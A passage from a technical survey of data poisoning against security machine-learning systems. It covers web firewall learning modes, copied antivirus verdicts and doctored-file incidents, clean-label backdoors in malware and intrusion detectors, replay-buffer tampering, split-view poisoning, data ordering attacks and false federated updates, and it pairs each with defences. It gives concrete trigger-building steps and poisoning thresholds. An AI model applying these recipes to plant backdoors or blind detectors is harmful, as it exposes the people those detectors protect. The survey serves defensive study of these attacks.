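| A special character appears in at least 90% of a field's values | 74% | Supply most of the field's traffic |
| The existing firewall raised no alarm | 73% | Use attacks that its signatures miss |
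| The server responded successfully | 73% | Send requests that the application accepts |
| At least 50 network addresses | 57% | Use a network of hijacked computers |
| At least 50 observations | 57% | Repeat the request |
| Activity spread over at least 12 hours | 57% | Wait |
| At most 30 requests from one address | 53% | Use more addresses |

The study also tested all 128 combinations of signals and calculated each signal's average contribution. The character rule accounted for about 40% of the total improvement, and the firewall alarms and server responses for about 26% each. The requirements for many addresses, many observations and a long time span contributed 2% or 3% each. The limit per address, which WAPP leaves off by default, contributed nothing.

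Source diversity and time spread are weak signals because an attacker can imitate them. The researchers simulated an attacker who met both requirements by using 60 addresses over more than 12 hours. The attack still failed in all 20 tests, but only because the target character never appeared in more than half of the field's values, well short of the 90% required.

The character rule works by forcing the attacker to send many more values than legitimate users do. If a field receives 1,000 legitimate values and none contains a certain symbol, the attacker has to send 9,000 values that contain it. This is much easier on a field that few people use. If the field receives ten legitimate values during the learning window, 90 malicious ones are enough, and an attacker with 60 addresses could send one or two from each.

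### The cost of the strictest signal

The character rule also blocks a lot of legitimate input. With WAPP's default defences on, no test attack got through either the username field or the comment field, even at a poisoning rate of 10%. But the username rule rejected 12 of 15 legitimate values, and the comment rule rejected every legitimate value. In the researchers' collection of comments, commas appeared in 47% of the texts and full stops in 73%, too rarely for the rule to allow either. The test that produced the 90% resilience figure had a false positive rate of only 2%, but it included no fields rich in punctuation.

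An operator can lower the 90% requirement. On a more varied set of usernames, the default rule blocked 28 of 43 legitimate values, while a requirement of 10% blocked none and still stopped all 13 attacks. But the lower requirement makes poisoning easier. In the example with 1,000 legitimate values, the attacker would need about 111 malicious values instead of 9,000. An operator can instead allow particular characters by hand after checking whether attacks on that field need them.

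WAPP's score would not have exposed the bad username rule. The rule scored 0.77, above the study's advisory cut-off of 0.59, even though it blocked 65% of legitimate usernames. The score measures how much evidence supports a rule, and a patient attacker with many addresses can add to that evidence. Replaying realistic requests revealed the false alarms, but this step could miss poisoning if the test attacks don't include the attacker's method.

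All of these tests used practice sites and generated traffic. A real site would have more varied users, and its attackers could study the filter, so the 0.2% and 0.5% thresholds are best read as evidence that very little poisoned data can be enough.

### What commercial firewalls require

Vendors have sold firewalls with similar learning modes for years. The comparison below draws on Imperva's *Dynamic Profiling* (2014), F5's *Changing How a Security Policy is Built*, Fortinet's *ML Based Anomaly Detection*, and product guides from VMware and NetScaler. These documents describe how the products work but are not evidence of how well the products resist poisoning.

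| Product | Evidence required from ordinary traffic | How learned rules take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Imperva SecureSphere | By default, 50 addresses or users and 50 repeats, for at least 12 different hours | Automatically |
| F5 BIG-IP ASM | Enough traffic from various users over time, depending on the chosen learning speed | Automatically or after approval |
| Fortinet FortiWeb | 400 samples for a first model, then a stability check at 1,200 | Automatically |
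| VMware Avi | An adjustable number of occurrences and confidence level | Automatically, if the operator turns this on |
| NetScaler | By default, one user session | After an administrator's review |

Imperva's requirements are the most explicit, and WAPP uses the same figures of 50 addresses and 12 hours. These requirements would keep out a single scanner that runs for an afternoon. But even if they mean 50 repeats in each of the 12 hours, an attacker with 50 addresses could meet them by sending one request an hour from each address. Imperva's SecureSphere also ignores known attacks and requests that produce server errors, and in WAPP's tests, such signals helped much more than the address and time requirements.

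FortiWeb's stability check tests whether new patterns are still appearing. It would delay learning on a site that is changing quickly, but an attacker who sends the same pattern throughout would not trigger that delay. According to Fortinet's *Configuring anomaly detection policy*, an earlier version of FortiWeb accepted at most 30 samples from each address by default. At that limit, 14 addresses could supply all 400 samples for the first model.

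As a second safeguard, FortiWeb has models that Fortinet trains on thousands of known attacks. A customer's traffic can't poison these models directly, but FortiWeb uses them to check requests that the locally learned model has already flagged as anomalous. If poisoning has led the local model to classify an attack as normal, the second check may never happen.

F5 gives operators more time to catch a mistake. *Changing How a Security Policy is Built* (version 12.1) says the system puts most new elements into "staging", a trial period before enforcement. F5's *Reference* for its policy builder recommends the slow learning speed when an attack is likely during learning. Slow learning requires more samples, so, like a longer learning window, it mainly helps against brief attacks.

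In NetScaler's standard mode, an administrator decides whether to deploy each suggested rule, so the default of one session is less weak than it looks. Protection then depends on how carefully the administrator reads a list of up to 2,000 suggestions for each security check. Citrix's *Dynamic profiling* describes a newer mode in which the firewall deploys a suggestion automatically unless somebody rejects it within a grace period, so a bad rule can take effect because a busy administrator didn't review it. NetScaler also lets operators require a pattern to appear in a minimum percentage of sessions, much like WAPP's character rule, but the default is 0%.

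All five products can treat chosen IP addresses as trusted, and most can learn from those addresses alone. This is the closest an operator can get to learning only from attack-free traffic. Before a site opens to the public, staff could use it from office computers while the firewall learns. They probably won't use it the way customers will, so the first rules may block customers with unusual names or foreign addresses. The trusted computers also become much more useful to an attacker. By default, F5's firewall needs only one session from a trusted address to change a rule or suggest a change, so malware on one office computer could have more influence than dozens of strangers.

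## Planted samples in malware and intrusion detectors

A malware detector has to learn from files found all over the world, whereas a web firewall can learn from the traffic of the one site it protects. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, estimate that a good detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs. Harmless programs are especially hard to cover, because many companies write their own software and popular programs exist in many versions. Security companies therefore share files, and often their labels too. An attacker who plants a file in this exchange may reach several companies' detectors at once.

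### How one company's verdict becomes another's label

In *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, Batchelder and Jia (2013) described how Microsoft, where both worked, produced antivirus signatures. Customers' computers and other security companies sent in files and reports about files. Automated systems inspected each file, ran it, and checked how other companies' products classified it. A classifier combined this evidence with the file's reputation and decided whether it was malicious. Another program then wrote a signature for customers' antivirus software to look for.

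Much of the sharing goes through VirusTotal, a Google service that accepts files from anyone. It scans each file with many antivirus products and shares the file and the verdicts with security companies, which can use the verdicts as labels. In EMBER, a public dataset of 1.1 million Windows programs that researchers use to train malware detectors, every malicious file had been flagged by at least 40 of these products.

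Counting antivirus verdicts on a file works best when each product reaches its verdict independently. If nine companies copy a tenth, the file gets ten verdicts based on one product's judgment, and anyone who later counts the verdicts can't distinguish them from ten independent ones.

Antivirus companies had a commercial reason to copy each other's detections. In Securelist's *On the way to better testing*, the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab explained that magazines ordered cheap product tests with up to a million files. Testers couldn't check that many, so they classified many of them by scanning them with several products. A company that correctly ignored a harmless file could then lose marks because its competitors had flagged it.

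The post also describes two experiments. In 2009, a German computer magazine created a clean file, asked Kaspersky Lab to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 products flagged the file. Kaspersky Lab then repeated the test with 20 clean files, adding false detections for ten of them. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged those ten.

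Kaspersky Lab acknowledged that some of these companies probably hadn't copied anything, because overcautious detection rules can also flag an unfamiliar file. The other ten files could have served as a control, but the post doesn't report how many companies flagged them. ESET, a rival company, pointed out in *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several companies had detected only one or two of the files. Copying clearly influenced some verdicts, but it's impossible to tell from the experiment how many.

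Another Russian antivirus company, Dr.Web, ran a similar test without adding any false detections of its own. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later about half of the products did. The first few false detections must have come from companies other than Dr.Web, and others may then have copied them.

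Kaspersky Lab and ESET jointly recommended testing products on small sets of properly checked samples (Kalkuhl and Harley, *Cascading false positives*). This would reduce the incentive to copy, though companies would still need one another's files.

### Doctored printer software

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began flagging a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a small utility as malware. Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, reported that the errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. Someone had caused the errors by planting a batch of several hundred files the day before.

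The attacker took clean programs and inserted fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and other companies used to detect malware. According to Batchelder and Jia's slides, the fragments went into the part of each file that stores resources such as icons and text. The attacker then uploaded the files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

Microsoft's system classified the doctored files as disguised malware. It then generated broad signatures, meant to catch related files as well, from code that the doctored files shared with the clean originals. Customers' antivirus software therefore blocked the originals. Signatures based only on the inserted fragments would have done little harm.

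This was poisoning because the system learned a rule from examples the attacker chose, even though the result was signatures and not a retrained neural network. The attack was difficult to stop by checking labels because the doctored files did contain pieces associated with malware.

Batchelder and Jia counted about 300 such files between 6 March and 12 April. From late April they found about 2,000 more, this time made of junk and apparently designed to match the short checksums in some of Microsoft's signatures. Many companies passed the files on. Two of the files reached the August test set of AV-Test, an independent testing laboratory, so a product could have earned credit for flagging a file that no real user had ever encountered.

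Microsoft began automatically detecting doctored clean files and limited each file's signature to match only that file. It also replaced the weak checksums with a stronger hash and stopped its automated rules from giving credit for detections. Batchelder and Jia wanted companies to vouch for the origin of the samples they shared. That would have helped in this case because nobody had seen these files on a real computer.

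Kaspersky Lab had suffered a similar attack a few months earlier. Its co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky (2015), wrote in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* that the company received several dozen doctored copies of programs from the game platform Steam and the internet companies Mail.ru and Tencent. Its systems stored the copies as malicious, and they stayed in the database for some time with no visible effect. When the real publishers released updates, Kaspersky's products flagged the new versions because they looked so much like the doctored copies.

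### The accusation against Kaspersky Lab

In August 2015, Reuters published *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015), in which two anonymous former employees accused Kaspersky Lab of attacks of this kind. They said the company had spent more than a decade secretly tricking competitors into flagging clean files. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. The former employees said Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies that copied his products. They described engineers adding bad code to common programs and sending the results anonymously to VirusTotal.

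Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign. It said its 2010 experiment was a single test with 20 harmless files, which it made public afterwards. When Reuters later asked about some emails, Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that they came from anonymous sources and might not be legitimate.

The evidence that attacks happened is much better than the evidence about who carried them out. Microsoft and Kaspersky Lab both described the doctored files they received, and AVG's former chief technology officer told Reuters of waves of bad samples that lasted about four years. But *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, the full Reuters text as published by iTnews, states that Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer case. The two former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Batchelder had told his staff not to look for the culprit. Avast's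 chief operating officer suspected malware writers who wanted to have fun at the industry's expense.

The 2010 experiment doesn't settle the matter either. It shows that Kaspersky Lab knew false verdicts could spread, but by then the company had told journalists and competitors so, and anyone who followed the industry could have had the idea.

Companies have since become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict without checking it. *AI under Attack*, a 2019 Kaspersky Lab white paper by Chistyakov and Andreev, says that the company compares every labelled file from an outside feed with its own databases. This check catches a doctored copy of a program the company already knows, but it is less useful for a new program that no database contains.

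### A flood of ransomware variants

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case called "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports about one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Somebody had uploaded many samples of the ransomware to a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time. The samples all had the same compile time (the recorded moment when a program was built), and their code was 74% to 98% similar.

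McAfee found that the uploader had used a tool that rewrites a program's code to produce variants. Some of the variants wouldn't run, but antivirus products still classified them as the same ransomware. A detector trained on them might learn to recognize traces of the rewriting tool, or give too much weight to that ransomware family.

MITRE records this as a real incident by an unknown actor, but its entry includes no references and no measurement of harm to any detector. The entry is good evidence that someone flooded a shared source with artificial samples. It is less certain that the uploader meant to poison a detector, because a person testing which variants antivirus products could recognize might have left much the same traces.

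### Building a backdoor from harmless files

The attacks on Microsoft and Kaspersky Lab caused false positives. In 2020, Severi and colleagues studied how to cause false negatives instead, by planting a backdoor that lets malware through whenever it carries a certain pattern. Their attacker can upload files but can't control the antivirus products that label them, so the planted files must be harmless for "benign" to be the correct label.

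The researchers tested the attack mainly on EMBER. Its training set has 600,000 labelled programs, half of them malicious, and describes each program with 2,351 features, such as its size, its compile time and how many web addresses it contains. One detector, LightGBM, combined many decision trees, and another was a neural network. The attack has five steps:

1. Find features that strongly influence the detector, and choose a value for each. Together these values form the trigger.
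2. Change harmless programs so that they have those values.
3. Upload the programs, and let antivirus products label them as benign.
4. Wait for a security company to train a detector on them.
5. Give malware the same values before releasing it.

For the first step, the researchers used SHAP, a method for explaining a model's decisions. SHAP approximates the detector's output for a file $x$ as

$$g(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \phi_j x_j$$

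where $x_j$ is the file's $j$th feature, $M$ is the number of features, $\phi_0$ is a starting value and $\phi_j$ measures how much that feature contributes. Positive contributions push the decision towards "malicious" and negative ones towards "benign". Adding up a feature's contributions across many files shows how much the detector relies on it.

Suppose a detector gives a piece of malware a total score of 2, which it converts into an 88% probability that the file is malicious. If training on the planted files makes the detector subtract 4 whenever the trigger is present, adding the trigger lowers the score to −2 and the probability to 12%, even though the malicious code is still there.

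The attacker could choose the values in two main ways. For an "independent" trigger, the attacker takes the most influential features and gives each a value that is rare or only weakly indicates whether a file is malicious. Few genuine examples then counteract the planted ones, but the combination is so unusual that after three or four features, no real program in the dataset matches it. For a "combined" trigger, the attacker starts with a value that is common in harmless programs, then picks each further value from the programs that have all the values chosen so far. Hundreds or thousands of real programs may match the final combination, so the planted files are harder to pick out.

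The table shows how much malware each detector missed once the malware carried the trigger. For the Windows detectors, the figures include only malware that the detector had recognized before the attack.

| Detector | Features the attacker could change | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, decision trees | Any | Independent, 8 features | 0.25% | 69% |
| Windows, decision trees | Any | Independent, 8 features | 1% | 97% |
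| Windows, decision trees | Any | Independent, 16 features | 0.25% | 98% |
| Windows, neural network | Any | Combined, 32 features | 1% | 95% |
| Windows, decision trees | 17 | Independent, 17 features | 1% | 44% |
| Windows, decision trees | 17 | Combined, 17 features | 1% | 17% |
| PDF files | Editable ones | Combined, 30 features | 1.5% | 79% |
| Android apps | Editable ones | Combined, 30 features | 2% | 57% |

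When the attacker could modify any feature, the decision-tree detector's accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. A release test that contains no files with the trigger would therefore miss the backdoor.

### Files that still run

The best results in the table assume that the attacker can set any feature to any value that occurs in harmless programs. In practice, changing a feature means changing the file, and a careless change can stop the program from working. Most of EMBER's features are also hashed, so many different details of a file share one number, and it is hard to edit the file to produce a chosen value. Severi and colleagues found only 35 features they could edit directly, and 17 remained after they removed those that depended on several others.

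With only these 17 features and a 1% poisoning rate, the independent trigger hid 44% of the malware from the decision-tree detector, and the combined trigger hid 17%. Doubling the number of planted files made the attack about as strong as the unrestricted version was at 1%.

To check whether the modified files still worked, the researchers tried to add each of two triggers to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs. They ran the modified programs for up to two minutes in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does. They were able to add the trigger for the decision-tree detector to 75 of the harmless programs, and all 75 still looked harmless. Only 47 of the malicious programs still behaved maliciously with the trigger added. Most failures occurred because the program was already larger than the file size the trigger required.

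These losses don't protect the defender much. An attacker can test the modified malware and release only what works, or write new malware that fits the trigger. The sandbox may also have missed some working malware, since 7 of the 100 malicious programs looked harmless in it even before modification.

The number of files is a bigger obstacle. Planting one per cent takes 6,000 files in EMBER's training set, but 500,000 in a set of 50 million. The study varied the number of planted files in a training set of fixed size, so it can't show whether 6,000 would still be enough in a much larger one. A large upload may also attract attention. Compile time was one of the 17 features, and identical compile times were among the clues McAfee found in the ransomware case.

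The attacker also has to know which features the detector uses. They don't need a copy of the detector, because a trigger designed for one model often worked against another, though less well. When the attacker had only a different model, a fifth of the training data and the 17 editable features, detection of marked malware fell by about 11% at a 1% poisoning rate and 40% at 4%.

### Finding the planted files

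Severi and colleagues tried three ways to remove the planted files before training. An isolation forest identifies files that are easy to separate from the rest. Spectral signatures flag files that stand out along the main direction in which the data vary. HDBSCAN finds dense groups, on the theory that files with the same trigger will lie close together. The researchers applied all three to only the 32 most important features, because they assumed an attacker would use influential ones.

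The next table gives results for the decision-tree detector, with 6,000 planted files and triggers made from the 17 editable features. The independent trigger is the one that hid 44% of malware.

| Method | Planted files removed, independent trigger | Planted files removed, combined trigger | Harmless files also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 6,000 | 204 | 9,000–11,500 |
| Spectral signatures | 961 | 328 | 45,000 |
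| HDBSCAN | 3,372 | 1,607 | 93,000–115,000 |

The isolation forest found every file planted with the conspicuous trigger, but it also flagged about 4% of the harmless files. It missed nearly all the files planted with the trigger that imitated real programs. That trigger hid only 17% of malware, however, so an attacker restricted to editable features had to choose between an effective attack and an inconspicuous one. When the isolation forest used all 2,351 features instead of 32, it found only about 1% of the planted files.

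Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, later developed a defence that needs no verified clean data. This is useful because experts have to check security data by hand, which is expensive. The method relies on the fact that planted examples in a clean-label attack all carry the label "benign", and that there are relatively few of them:

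1. Keep only the most important features, for example 4 for network traffic or 16 for program files.
2. Sort the examples labelled benign into clusters of similar ones.
3. Assume that the largest cluster is clean, and train a model on it together with all the malicious examples.
4. Measure how badly this model does on each remaining cluster, add the clusters with the lowest error to the training data, and retrain.
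5. Repeat until 80% of the clusters are in, then treat the rest as suspicious.

The defender can discard the suspicious clusters or "patch" them by replacing their most important features with values from examples that passed. Patching destroys the trigger but keeps some of the other information.

The researchers tested the method on a detector for traffic from Neris, a network of hijacked computers. Discarding suspicious clusters cut the attack's success rate to between 0% and 6.45%. When they patched the clusters instead, the attack succeeded up to 11% of the time, but the decision-tree detector usually performed better on clean traffic. A trigger generated to resemble normal traffic got more planted examples past the defense, but the attack was weaker.

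For comparison, the team tried Selective Amnesia, a defence that makes a neural network forget what it has learned and then retrains it on verified clean data. Even with clean data equal to 5% of the training set, it cut the attack's success only from about 65% to 30%.

The 2024 method depends on the largest cluster being clean, which is a reasonable assumption when an attacker adds a few very similar examples. An attacker who knew about the defence would try to make planted examples fall into large, ordinary clusters, much as the combined trigger does for programs.

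### Ten network records in a million

A backdoor in a network detector may need a far lower poisoning rate. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to classify flows. A flow summarizes one connection between computers, including how long it lasted and how many packets (small units of data) it carried per second. The training data came from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset with more than 80 features for each flow. The researchers conclude that altering 0.001% of the training data is enough to plant an effective backdoor.

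That is one record in 100,000. The paper doesn't give the size of its training set, but at that rate a set of 10 million flows would contain only 100 altered ones.

The trigger is an unusual value in one or two features. Timing features were the most effective single triggers, especially the total time between packets and the longest gap between them. Packet rates were weaker alone but very effective in pairs. A trigger combining a flow's duration with the total time between the sender's packets left accuracy on ordinary traffic at about 97%.

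The paper's results for brute-force attacks, in which an attacker repeatedly guesses passwords, show how quickly the backdoor became reliable. The last column shows the effect of a defence called fine-pruning.

| Poisoning rate | Altered records per million | Attack flows that passed | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 50 | 100% | 26% |
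| 0.01% | 100 | 100% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 100% | 1% |

The detector still caught most of these brute-force flows at the headline rate of 0.001%. Some other triggers worked much better at the lowest rates, averaged over four kinds of attack. For brute-force attacks, a safer estimate of the rate needed for a dependable backdoor is 0.005%, which is still only 500 records in 10 million.

Spelter and colleagues assume that the attacker has limited control over the training data and can't see inside the model, but they don't explain how the attacker would get that control. An intruder with write access to the stored flows could change 100 of them in moments. An outsider with add-only access could easily open 100 connections, but those connections would also have to produce the right feature values and enter the training data with the right label.

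The feature values are hard to control because they depend on one another. Pausing between packets to increase the total gap also makes the flow last longer and lowers its packets per second. Features of the return traffic depend partly on how the other computer responds. In a 2024 paper, Severi and colleagues note that such dependencies make it particularly hard to turn a trigger in the data into real traffic.

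The trigger also has to leave the attack usable. Long pauses only slow down password guessing, but they make a traffic flood largely ineffective. The study measured a detector's response to altered records and did not send any attacks across a network, so it is strong evidence of what an intruder in the database could do, but weaker evidence of what an outsider who can only send traffic could do.

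To find the trigger, Spelter and colleagues train a second model on a small set of trusted data. They change one feature at a time in both models and look for features to which the suspect model responds very differently. They need the comparison because clean detectors are also very sensitive to some features. In one test, the poisoned feature ranked only 21st when they examined the suspect model alone.

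The comparison ranked flow duration clearly first when it was the trigger. When the trigger was the total time between packets in the return traffic, that feature ranked second, slightly behind the return packet rate. An analyst would therefore need to check several features near the top of the list.

Once the defender knows the trigger, they can either remove the training records that carry it and retrain, or use fine-pruning, which switches off the parts of the neural network that respond most to the trigger and then briefly trains the rest on clean data. Fine-pruning nearly eliminated the backdoor in four of the five cases in the table, but in the other, 26% of attack flows still passed. The researchers tested only one dataset and one type of model. Both the comparison and the pruning need data that the defender already trusts.

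## Tampering with stored data and the training run

An attacker who can reach the stored data or the training program can edit a label, replace a file or change the order in which the program reads its examples. An attacker who can only plant files from outside depends on a security company to collect them, label them as the attacker intended and train on them.

| Attacker | Access needed | Trace left |
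|---|---|---|
| An insider, or an intruder with an insider's login | Permission to edit stored examples or labels | Entries in the database log, and differences from older copies |
| A compromised data supplier | Control of the data before delivery | Often none in the buyer's systems, though the supplier's logs may show the change |
| The new owner of a hijacked download location | Control of one web address on a dataset's list | A change in the address's registration, and files that differ from earlier downloads |
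| A participating device | Control of one computer that contributes to a shared model | The false update, if the server keeps it |

These traces help only if somebody keeps and can interpret them. A labelling contractor changes labels all day, so a dishonest correction looks much like an honest one in the log. A supplier's changes are even harder to find, because the buyer may never have had an unaltered copy to compare with the delivery.

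### Changing stored labels

Relabelling existing records takes fewer changes than adding new ones. Suppose a database contains 100 nearly identical records of an attack, all labelled malicious, and the detector follows the majority. An outsider has to add 101 similar records labelled benign to outvote them. Someone with write access only has to relabel 51, because each change removes a correct example and adds a wrong one. Relabelling also leaves the number of records the same, so checking the size of the dataset won't detect it.

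Some models tolerate wrong labels better than others. In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) compared four types of model on three public datasets of traffic from the internet of things (networked devices such as cameras and industrial sensors). Two of them combine many decision trees. In a random forest the trees vote, and in gradient boosting each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. The other two are a neural network and logistic regression, which adds up weighted features.

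Wrong labels did more damage than the other three attacks in the study, which added extreme values, added artificial outliers or made malicious records resemble benign ones. Wrong labels cut accuracy by up to 40%, with the largest losses in logistic regression and the neural network and smaller losses in the tree-based models. A likely reason is that a wrong label mostly affects a tree's decisions about similar records, while in logistic regression it shifts the single boundary used to classify every record.

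The study doesn't report what share of the labels the researchers changed, or whether 40% means percentage points, so it is better evidence about which models are fragile than about how many wrong labels a detector can tolerate. Accuracy can also mask poor detection of rare attacks. On one dataset, the random forest was 99.3% accurate before any poisoning, but its F1 score was 74%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught.

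### Corrupting a replay buffer

Retraining a detector on all its past data takes time and computing power, so some systems train only on new data. A neural network updated this way tends to forget what it learned before. One remedy is a replay buffer, a saved sample of old examples that the training program mixes into every update.

*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) tested such a detector on 1.14 million network flows. The detector learned benign traffic and seven kinds of attack in four stages of two classes each. Without a buffer of earlier flows, it was 0.52% accurate after the last stage. With a buffer containing 1% of them, it was 99.5% accurate.

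The researchers then assumed an attacker who could edit the buffer but not the model. In one attack, they gave every stored flow a wrong label. In the other, they planted a backdoor by giving some stored flows a particular pattern of packet timing and labelling them benign.

| Share of earlier flows in the buffer | Accuracy, all stored labels wrong | Accuracy, backdoor | F1 score, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
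| No attack, for comparison | 99.95% | 99.95% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 0.53% | 99.9% | 96.8% |
| 5% | 0.52% | 99.8% | 90.5% |
| 10% | 0.52% | 97.8% | 89.3% |

The percentages in the first column are the size of the buffer, not the share of it that the attacker changed, which was always 100% in the label attack. A 1% buffer contained only about 6,800 flows by the last update, but changing their labels reduced accuracy about as much as having no buffer. The two attack classes from the final stage make up 0.52% of the test flows, so a detector that recognized only those classes would get almost exactly the same score.

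A small buffer gives the attacker a lot of influence because each stored flow represents about 100 original ones. The training program also reuses the buffer at every update. If the program no longer has the original data, a wrong label can keep reinforcing the same mistake in the detector, with little correct data to offset it.

The experiment doesn't show how long the damage from one brief break-in would last, because the researchers changed the labels again each time the program rebuilt the buffer. Benign traffic also appeared only in the first stage, whereas a real network carries it every day. In separate tests that included it in every stage, the detector without a buffer finished with 77% accuracy. This suggests a corrupted buffer might do less damage in practice, but 77% of the test flows were benign, so a detector could get that score while missing nearly every attack.

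An operator would notice the label attack at once but could easily overlook the backdoor. In six of nine measurements, 95% to 100% of attack flows with the chosen timing passed as benign. The other three results exceeded 100%, which is impossible. Ariffin and colleagues explain that their calculation attributed every extra error to newly altered flows, which inflated the result when there were few such flows or when the attack targeted the same class twice. The backdoor clearly worked, but its exact success rate is uncertain. Like Spelter and colleagues, the researchers tested altered records rather than live traffic.

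### Downloads that change after somebody lists them

Some datasets are too large to distribute easily, or contain material that their creators have no right to copy. The creators instead publish a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and users download the files themselves. If someone replaces a file after the creators have checked it, later users get the new file with the old caption or label.

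Anyone can buy an expired domain and decide what its addresses return, so an attacker can replace images that a dataset links to. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues called this split-view poisoning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), and searched lists of images for expired domains. At 2022 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. With $10,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each dataset for which the team calculated a price.

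Carlini and colleagues studied datasets built from website snapshots taken at predictable times. An attacker can edit a Wikipedia page just before a snapshot, which will keep the false text even if a volunteer removes it from the page minutes later. They estimated that such edits could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

A list of phishing pages has the same weakness as these datasets, which were not built for security. Phishing sites often disappear within days, and their domain names may later be for sale. An attacker could buy one and put an ordinary shop's login page there. Anyone who then downloaded the listed pages would get a harmless page labelled as phishing, and a detector trained on enough of these might start to block real shops.

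The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, and the dataset's list of addresses doesn't change. The attacker can also return the altered file only to programs that appear to be downloading the dataset, so someone who checks the address in a browser sees nothing odd. The best evidence of the change is an earlier copy of the file, or a cryptographic hash that the dataset's creators published with the list.

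### Changing only the order of the examples

An attacker can also interfere with training without altering any data. Many models learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model a little after each small batch of examples:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L_k(\theta_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the model's parameters before step $k$, $L_k$ is its error on that step's batch, and $\eta$ controls the size of the adjustment. The gradient $\nabla L_k$ shows how the error changes with each parameter. Each adjustment starts from the result of the previous one, so the order of the data matters. Training programs normally shuffle the data so that the order doesn't bias the result.

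A very simple detector could consist of one number, where 0 means "benign" and 1 means "malicious". The number starts at 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way towards each example's label. Suppose the detector learns from the same 50 benign and 50 malicious examples, with the same labels, in different orders. If the two kinds alternate, the number ends close to 0.5. It ends at 0.995 if all the benign examples come first, and at 0.005 if all the malicious ones do.

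Larger models have many more parameters and usually see each example several times, which makes a harmful order of the training data harder to find. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that finds one by training a second model alongside the target and using it to estimate the effect of different batches. The attack could slow or stop the target's learning. A single pass through the data in a harmful order sometimes undid all the progress the target had made.

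They could also plant a backdoor using only unaltered examples, by choosing ones whose combined effect on the parameters resembled that of poisoned examples. They tested the attack on image and text classifiers, so it is unclear how well it would work on a malware or network detector.

To change the order of the training examples, an attacker needs control of the software that selects and shuffles them, for instance through a compromised code library. Every data file still matches its hash afterwards, so an investigator would have to find the altered code or compare a log of the order used with the order the shuffling program should have produced. That comparison is possible only if the system saved the random seed, the starting number that lets someone repeat a shuffle.

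### False updates from participating devices

Some detectors learn from thousands of computers without collecting all their raw records. Each computer summarizes its own activity, and a server combines the summaries into a shared model. An attacker who controls one computer can send a false summary without access to the server or the other computers' data.

*A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021) describes tests of such a system at the security company F-Secure. Its detector learns which programs normally start which others. Microsoft Word often starts other programs, and many programs start the Windows command prompt, but Word very rarely does. When it does, the cause may well be a malicious attachment.

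The detector's score uses pointwise mutual information, which in its standard form is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of all launches in which program $a$ starts program $b$, $p(a)$ is the share in which $a$ starts anything, and $p(b)$ is the share in which anything starts $b$. A low value means that the pair is rarer than one would expect from how common the two programs are. F-Secure's system sorts launches into ten categories, from 1 for the most ordinary to 10 for the most suspicious.

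Suppose the computers report a million program launches. Word starts 10,000 of them, and 20,000 of them are launches of the command prompt. If the two were unrelated, Word would start the command prompt about 200 times, but the computers report only two cases, a hundredth of the expected number. One compromised computer then reports 1,630 false cases of Word starting the command prompt, the same number of false launches as in one of F-Secure's tests. The pair now appears about 6.5 times as often as expected, and the detector treats it as ordinary.

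F-Secure poisoned the update from one of 3,149 computers and moved chosen suspicious launches into category 1 or 2. No more than five other computers had reported any one of the chosen pairs, so, as with rare words in a spam filter, there was little genuine data to outweigh the false count.

Another attack falsely reported many other rare launches without changing the suspicious pair's count. This lowered the thresholds between categories and made the pair look less rare by comparison. The attack usually moved the pair from category 6 to category 4, but one example needed 60,862 false launches.

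To limit the influence of any single computer, the researchers combined the reported counts for each pair using either the median or an average that left out the largest half. Both methods stopped one computer from inflating the count of a chosen pair, but five computers working together defeated them in almost every case, and ten did so in every case. Even without an attack, these methods could move rare and highly suspicious launches into category 1, which is what the attacker wants.

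False updates were recognizable because they contained an unusually large share of rare launches. F-Secure built a second anomaly detector to look for this pattern, and it found every false update in tests with 1,000 of them. When the researchers spread an attack over 50 computers, the detector missed at most one. The server has to check the updates before combining them, since the combined total doesn't show which computer reported what.

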